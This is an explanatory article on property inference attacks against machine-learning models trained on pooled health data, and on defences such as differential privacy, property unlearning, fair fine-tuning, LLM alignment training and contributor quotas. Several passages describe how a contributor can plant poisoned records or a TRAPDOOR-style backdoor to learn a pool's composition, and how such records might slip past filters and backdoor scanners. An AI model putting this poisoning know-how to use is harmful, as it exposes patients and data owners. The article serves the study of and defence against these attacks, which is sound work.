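A developer may be willing to prove a fact about its training data without showing anyone the records. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to do this, one of which uses property inference. The developer gives the model's weights to a checker, who uses shadow models to train a classifier to predict whether the training data had the required mix.

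On X-rays of children's hands, the researchers set this classifier to accept 5% of models with the wrong mix. It accepted 96% of the models trained on about 20% female patients, but only 53% of those trained on about 50%, even with a margin of ten percentage points either way. Inference was therefore weakest near an even balance, where regulators would probably want to use it. A dishonest developer could also fool the classifier by slightly altering the model's first layer. After the classifier was trained on altered models, this trick worked at most 2% of the time in most of the X-ray tests, but still worked 25% of the time when the required share was around 60%.

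The second way is cryptographic. The developer splits every number in the dataset into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two independent servers. Neither server can read the data alone, but together they can count the women and train the model, which proves that the model came from the dataset they counted. The proof is always correct as long as the servers follow the rules and do not collude. However, training this way is slow and moves a lot of data. Training one small model took 18 to 35 minutes and moved 229 to 1,438 gigabytes, while counting alone moved about 0.01 gigabytes.

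Duddu and colleagues recommend combining the methods. The checker tries inference first, and an honest developer who fails can ask for the cryptographic version. A later paper, *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), uses special hardware instead. A sealed part of the processor measures the dataset, trains the model and signs a statement that links the two. This adds little overhead to training for a developer who already uses such hardware, but the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

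Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else, would remove the need for special hardware or a pair of servers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that a language model's training data stayed within quotas, such as a limit on each language. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) covers ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and weights and auditors can later ask questions about them. The same survey, however, describes proofs of training as much harder than proofs of a single prediction.

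All of these proofs apply to the records as the developer supplies them. If the records list the wrong sex for half of the patients, a valid proof will still certify the wrong sex ratio.

### What developers have to disclose

STANDING Together, an international project, published 29 recommendations on health datasets in December 2024. The project asks those who release a dataset to describe which groups it includes, which are missing, and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity. It asks developers who use the data to report how their models perform for the groups at risk of worse results. The recommendations are voluntary, so they help only when a journal, funder or buyer insists on them.

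Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act is stricter, but it does not require publication. Training data for high-risk systems must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended use, with suitable statistical properties for the people concerned. Developers must check the data for harmful biases and gaps, and record this work in technical documentation for regulators. The hospital receives instructions that should include results for particular groups and information about the training data where appropriate. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act's original timetable set the start date as August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

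From January 2025, a US federal rule required suppliers of certified health-record software to tell users more about the predictive tools they provide, including how well the training data represented demographic groups and how valid and fair the predictions were. This information went to hospitals and clinics, not to the public. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements, so the disclosure may not last.

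The Food and Drug Administration does not regulate some decision-support software as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The agency's nonbinding guidance recommends describing the underlying data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their patients.

### Where a leak could still add something

An auditor has no reason to plant records in a dataset whose composition is already published. TCGA is such a dataset, so it is an odd choice for demonstrating TRAPDOOR. An auditor could learn something new from the method only when the data comes from a private pool whose owners neither publish its composition nor test the model on each group.

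Even there, the owners could do better by agreeing to count the women in the pool together. Each of the ten hospitals in the sepsis pool could split its number of women into two shares that add up to it, modulo 100,000. A hospital with 300 women might send 74,120 to one server and 26,180 to another, which add up to 100,300 and wrap around to 300. Each server would add up its ten shares, and combining the two totals would give the number of women in the pool without revealing any one hospital's figure. The curious hospital could then subtract its own count and get an exact answer to its original question, with everyone's consent and without involving the model.

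A backdoor would still be useful if the other hospitals refused to count patients with the attribute or had never recorded it, provided the auditor could meet TRAPDOOR's requirements for similar data and repeated training.

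## Which defences work?

Several defences against property inference exist, and some work well against the attacks their designers tried. But no designer seems to have tested one against an attacker who also plants records. For a pool like the sepsis one, ordinary checks on what each hospital contributes may protect large groups better than the specialised methods.

### Why differential privacy does not hide a group's share

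In basic differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1. These factors multiply when more records change. Turning a pool of 3,000 women and 7,000 men into one of 7,000 women and 3,000 men means removing 4,000 men's records and adding 4,000 women's. At ε = 1, the probability of a result could therefore differ by a factor of up to e^8000 between the two pools, so the guarantee does nothing to hide the share of women. An ε of 1/8,000 would hide it, but the noise required would almost certainly ruin the model.

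The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is to limit how much each record can change the weights, then add random noise. *QuanText* points out that noise that averages to zero largely cancels out over many records, which leaves the shares close to their true values. Chase and colleagues think differential privacy could stop their attack only by making the model less accurate, because their theorem covers any learner that is close to optimal on both clean and poisoned data.

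*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* tested differential privacy on income-prediction models trained only on data from men. Without it, the models' accuracy differed by 14.3 percentage points between men and women, which is a clue to the sex of the people in the training data. With differential privacy, the difference was still 13.2 points at ε = 1 and 13.8 points at ε = 5.

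Differential privacy protects very small groups better. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the pool contains any of five patients with a rare disease. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee limits the change in the attacker's odds to a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, so an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 62% of the time. This holds whatever records the attacker planted, because the guarantee applies to every possible dataset. Strict differential privacy therefore helps most with the leaks that come closest to exposing individuals, though an ε of 0.1 would reduce accuracy more than the values in the income experiment.

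### Guarantees for a whole dataset

The Pufferfish framework, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012, generalises differential privacy by letting the data's owner decide what to protect. The owner lists pairs of statements that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, such as "30% of the patients are women" and "70% of the patients are women". The owner also lists the beliefs an attacker might hold about how the data arose. A method satisfies the guarantee if, under each of those beliefs,

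P(result | 30% women) ≤ e^ε · P(result | 70% women),

and the same holds with the two shares swapped. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings used this framework in 2022 to define attribute privacy, in which the secret is a fact about the dataset. With ε = 1, an attacker in the distinguishing game could be right at most 73% of the time.

Such a guarantee requires a lot of noise because the noise has to cover the whole difference that the share makes. In the invented example from the start, the sepsis rate among patients with a certain pattern is 32% if women make up 30% of the pool and 48% if they make up 70%. Suppose the company publishes this rate, based on 1,000 patients. Ordinary differential privacy with ε = 1 would add an average error of only about 0.1 percentage points, since one patient can hardly move the rate. Hiding the share of women at the same ε would add an average error of about 16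 points, which would make the published rate useless to a doctor. Results that barely depend on sex need less noise.

A model is much more complicated than a single published rate. According to *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, the theoretical frameworks for protecting facts about datasets still lack practical versions for machine-learning models. Nobody seems to have measured how much attribute privacy would reduce a clinical classifier's performance.

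### Removing the property from a model

Some defences aim only to defeat existing attacks. *Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) proposed property unlearning, which protects a trained neural network against an attacker who can read its weights. The defender first trains a meta-classifier as an attacker would, then adjusts the network's weights until the meta-classifier can no longer identify the correct share.

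This defence worked against the meta-classifier that the defender had used, with little loss of accuracy, but it did not generalise to others built for the same purpose. To find out why, Stock and colleagues used LIME, a tool that estimates which inputs drive a classifier's decision, and found that different meta-classifiers relied on different parts of the model. They suspect that a property leaves traces throughout the weights, and that removing them all after training would badly damage the model.

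A defence that only disguises the weights also fails if the attacker sees only predictions. Ganju and colleagues suggested multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant. In many networks this changes no predictions, so it might confuse someone reading the weights but would do nothing against the curious hospital.

Another approach is to stop the model from learning the property in the first place. Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, trained a network to predict COVID-19 test results from blood tests and vital signs at Oxford hospitals. Three helper networks tried to predict the patient's age, sex and ethnicity from the main network's internal numbers. Training rewarded the main network for diagnosing correctly and for making the helpers fail. In symbols, it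 minimised

L = L_main − λ(L_age + L_sex + L_ethnicity),

where each L is a network's prediction error and λ sets how much privacy counts. A second version had no helpers and instead disturbed the internal numbers during training in the direction that most increased the diagnostic error.

The table shows how well an attacker could recover each attribute, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

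| Attribute | No defence | Helper networks | Disturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Sex | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

In Oxford, the diagnostic score hardly changed, falling from 0.862 for the undefended network to 0.855 with helper networks and 0.857 with disturbed training. On patients from Bedfordshire, disturbed training lowered the score more, from 0.861 to 0.812, while helper networks lowered it to 0.851.

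These results probably overstate the protection. The attacker learned to read the undefended network's internal numbers, then tried the same method on the defended networks. A real attacker could build shadow models that include the defence and learn from those. Rohanian and colleagues also call this property inference, but the experiment concerned the attributes of individual patients and did not measure whether anyone could estimate the share of women.

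Even so, the idea might work against planted records without a trigger. If the model's internal numbers do not distinguish women from men, planting women's records with the label "sepsis" raises the predicted risk for both sexes. In the earlier example, with 10% poisoning and a clean probability of 40%, the model would predict 46% whether women made up 30% or 70% of the genuine patients. But using sex helps the model fit the planted records, so the defence would have to overcome that, and the company would have to guess which property the attacker cared about. The defence could also seriously reduce a cancer classifier's accuracy, because sex helps the model recognise ovarian cancer.

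Inf2Guard (Noorbakhsh et al., 2024) has a similar aim. It uses information theory to learn representations of the data that limit what several kinds of inference attack, including property inference, can reveal. Nobody seems to have tested it against planted records either.

### What fair fine-tuning proves

A model that treats two groups differently can reveal which one it trained on. Fair fine-tuning, which Naidu proposed in June 2026, is meant to remove that clue. The owner trains the model as usual, then trains it further on records from the group that the original data lacked, with a penalty for treating the groups differently. The further training also includes some of the original records so that the model does not forget them.

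The penalty applies to the equalized-odds gap, Δ. For the sepsis model, Δ is the larger of two differences between women and men, one in how often it predicts sepsis for patients who have it and the other in how often it does so for patients who do not. If the model detects 80% of women's cases and 70% of men's, and raises false alarms for 12% of women and 10% of men without sepsis, the differences are 0.10 and 0.02, so Δ is 0.10.

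The theorem also uses a shift weight, W, which measures how much the share of women differs between the two candidate populations D₀ and D₁ among patients with the same label:

W = Σ P(Y = y) · |P(woman | Y = y, D₁) − P(woman | Y = y, D₀)|,

where the sum runs over the two labels y. If women make up 30% of the patients with each label in one population and 70% in the other, W is 0.4. The theorem states that the attacker's advantage is at most Δ · W. Here that is 0.04, so an attacker in the distinguishing game would be right at most 52% of the time.

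The proof does not establish that guarantee, because it addresses a different problem from the attacker's. It bounds the difference in how often a single model predicts "sepsis" in the two populations. In the example, if 10% of patients have sepsis, the model flags about 1.1 percentage points more patients in the population with more women, which is within the bound. In the distinguishing game, a model has been trained on either D₀ or D₁, and the attacker has to determine which.

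Two perfectly fair models can be easy to tell apart. Suppose that sepsis is more common in women, but that women and men with the same diagnosis have the same range of temperatures. A model trained mostly on women might predict sepsis above 38.0°C, and one trained mostly on men above 38.5°C. Each model treats the sexes identically, so Δ is zero and, according to the theorem, an attacker could only guess which model it is. Yet the attacker can tell the models apart every time with a single query about a patient with a temperature of 38.2°C.

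The proof also assumes that each label is equally common in both populations. If a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises false alarms for 10% of other patients in both populations, Δ is zero. But if 10% of one population and 20% of the other have sepsis, the model flags 17% of the first and 24% of the second, a gap of seven points. Naidu acknowledges a similar problem when the attacker compares accuracy. In one experiment, a penalty five times the usual strength cut Δ to 1.3% but raised the accuracy gap to 10.8%, and the bound failed in eight of ten runs.

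At the usual strength, the defence greatly narrowed the accuracy gap for models trained on one group from a 2018 survey of Californians. The gap fell from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points for sex and from 15.3 to 3.7 for race. Accuracy for the original group also fell, from 79.6% to 75.7% for men and from 79.7% to 71.1% for white people. Results elsewhere were mixed, and the gap for race in a dataset of criminal defendants rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

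I would not credit the fairness penalty with most of this improvement.

Extra training on both groups without a penalty had already cut the gap for sex to 4.2 points. The gap was also small before any defence unless one group was missing altogether. When men made up 50% to 90% of the original data, it was at most 1.6 points. Naidu counts gaps below ten points as undetectable, but the simplest attack only involves checking which group the model predicts more accurately, and a small gap can be enough for that if it is consistent.

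The tests did not include planted records. The penalty might weaken an attack without a trigger, since planted records of women labelled "sepsis" make the model treat women differently and so widen Δ. It would probably miss TRAPDOOR's backdoor, because the owner measures Δ on ordinary records, which lack the trigger.

Fairness constraints can also cause a different kind of leak. Chang and Shokri found in 2021 that these constraints sometimes make membership inference easier, which Naidu attributes to the model overfitting statistics about each group. To equalise its errors, a model may have to fit a small group's few records very closely. A hospital that used fairness constraints to hide its share of Medicaid patients could therefore make it easier to tell whether a particular Medicaid patient's record was in the training data.

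### Language models and released text

Language models leak a group's share of their training data mainly through the text they generate, so a defender can change that text. In June 2026, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* tested this on models trained on conversations between patients and doctors. The defender chooses a target, such as 50% female patients, has the model write many messages and counts the women. Further training then favours messages from whichever sex falls short of the target. The researchers tried two standard methods for this training: DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, which scores groups of answers.

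The table gives results for models trained on whole conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. Errors are averages in percentage points. Always guessing 50% would give an error of about 13.

| Defence | Error of counting attack | Error of shadow-model attack | Answer quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Rebalanced training data | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
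| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Both methods defeated the counting attack but only partly blocked the shadow-model attack, which relies on how often certain words appear. After training, the frequency of "her" still correlated at about 0.9 with the true share of women when the researchers used new prompts. Rebalancing the data before training protected against both attacks without reducing performance here. However, it lowered accuracy on a set of medical calculation problems from 37.4% to 34.9%, and owners who cannot retrain the model cannot use it.

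The choice of target also matters. In a test with several diagnoses, the target was 5% for each. Mental disorders made up 5.1% of the real data, so the defence made the counting attack more accurate for that diagnosis, although the attacker would have no way of knowing this. The paper also warns that people could use the method to hide demographic bias that ought to be public.

*QuanText*, from September 2026, protects text that an owner wants to release. It lists possible mixes of attributes such as diagnosis and picks one at random from the few closest to the real mix. A language model then rewrites the records to match. For a single attribute, if the list has γ mixes and the method picks from the closest k, an attacker's best chance of guessing the true share rises by a factor of at most γ/k. With 12 mixes and a choice among three, a 10% chance becomes at most 40%. This bound assumes that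 the language model follows its instructions perfectly and that writing style reveals nothing about the real mix.

In tests on tweets, lowering γ/k from 12 to 2 raised the attack's average error from about 1 to 10 percentage points, while a combined quality score fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Tests on medical conversations showed a similar pattern. The attack's error stayed low against text generators with differential privacy at every setting from ε = 1 to ε = 4.

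The researchers did not test planted records, but the method's theoretical guarantee covers anything someone later does with the released text, including training a model on it together with planted records. A contributor who added records after the release could therefore learn no more about the original share than the altered text reveals. The method works only on text, so it would not help with a table of blood results.

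### Stopping the planted records

Rebalancing the whole pool fails once the attacker has planted records, although Suri and Evans also found it effective against ordinary property inference. Suppose the curious hospital plants 1,000 women's records among 9,000 genuine patients. Planted records make up 27% of all women's records if 30% of the genuine patients are women, and 14% if 70% are. Discarding women or men at random until the sexes are equal does not change those percentages, so the attacker can still infer the share of women among the genuine patients from the model's predictions for women.

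A quota for each hospital would work better. If every hospital has 1,000 patients and supplies exactly 300 women and 300 men, the curious hospital can plant at most 300 women's records alongside 2,700 genuine ones, whatever the true share of women. The quota discards 40% of the data and protects only the property it covers. No published test of this defence seems to exist, but its effect follows from the same counting as the attack.

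Other controls would affect the two kinds of attack differently.

| Control | Planted records without a trigger | TRAPDOOR |
|---|---|---|
| Checking records before training | Strong for large groups | Could catch wrong labels |
| Scanning the model for backdoors | No effect | Uncertain |
| Capping each contributor's share | Strong for large groups, weak for rare ones | Shortens the curve |
| Recording where data came from | Helps to find the culprit | Helps if someone already suspects a trigger |
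| Limiting queries | Slows the attack | Makes the curve noisier |

Early backdoor filters looked for a cluster of unusual records, but they needed some poisoned examples to work from. Sarkar and Maniatakos chose trigger values from the range of the genuine data so that planted records would blend in. The two sets of values largely overlap in their plot, but this does not show whether a filter would miss the planted records. TRAPDOOR also gives many patients the wrong tumour type, so a model trained on the other hospitals' records would often predict a different type from the planted label.

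Planted records without a trigger may look plausible individually but not as a batch. Suppose the curious hospital supplies 500 women, of whom 50 really had sepsis, and the company investigates any hospital where the sepsis rate among women exceeds 20%. The hospital can falsely label only 50 more women without being investigated. That is 0.5% of a pool of 10,000, while Chase and colleagues needed 4 to 5% on census data. Rare groups are harder to check because there are many of them and real rates vary widely when a hospital has few such patients. A strict filter could also throw out genuine records from a specialist hospital.

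Backdoor scanners examine the finished model for signs of a trigger, so they cannot detect attacks that don't use one. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that pushes records into one class, ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that encode a trigger, and MNTD trains meta-classifiers to recognise poisoned models. Sarkar and Maniatakos note that most such defences target deep neural networks, whereas their classifier was a logistic regression, which has no hidden neurons to stimulate. Its weights are easy to read, but a large weight on one of TRAPDOOR's genes would not look suspicious, since those genes differ between tumour types. Neural Cleanse could also miss the attribute trigger, which sends men and women to different classes.

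Capping each contributor's share of the training data works by reducing p, the fraction of records that are poisoned. At 10% poisoning, the label-only attack can tell a dataset with 30% women from one with 70% by querying women whose clean probability of sepsis is between about 0.31 and 0.42. At 1%, that range shrinks to between 0.483 and 0.493, and few real attackers could find such patients reliably. But a 1% cap requires at least a hundred contributors, because ten equal hospitals each supply a tenth of the pool however few records the company accepts. The cap also would not stop a test for a rare disease that needs only eight planted records. For TRAPDOOR, a cap would remove the later part of the accuracy curve.

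If the company records which hospital sent each record, it can retrain the model leaving out one hospital's records at a time and compare the predictions. In the earlier example, leaving out the curious hospital would lower the predicted risk for women with the pattern from 56% to 40%, a change that should be large enough to notice. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor unless the test records contained the trigger. Knowing where a record came from also does not show that it is accurate, and Chase and colleagues point out that cryptography and secure hardware offer no practical way to guarantee that contributors enter correct data.

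Query limits are the weakest of these controls against a hospital that uses the model every day. Chase and colleagues' attack needed 500 queries for the spam filter and 1,000 for the census model, which a busy hospital could spread over a few weeks of normal use. A limit would hamper TRAPDOOR, however. With 100 test records at each level of poisoning, a backdoor accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, enough to make the curves for 65% and 70% men hard to tell apart. Hiding the predicted probabilities helps more than limiting queries, because it rules out the most efficient version of SNAP and forces the attacker to plant more records. Neither measure applies in federated learning, because every participant has its own copy of the model and can query it as often as it likes.
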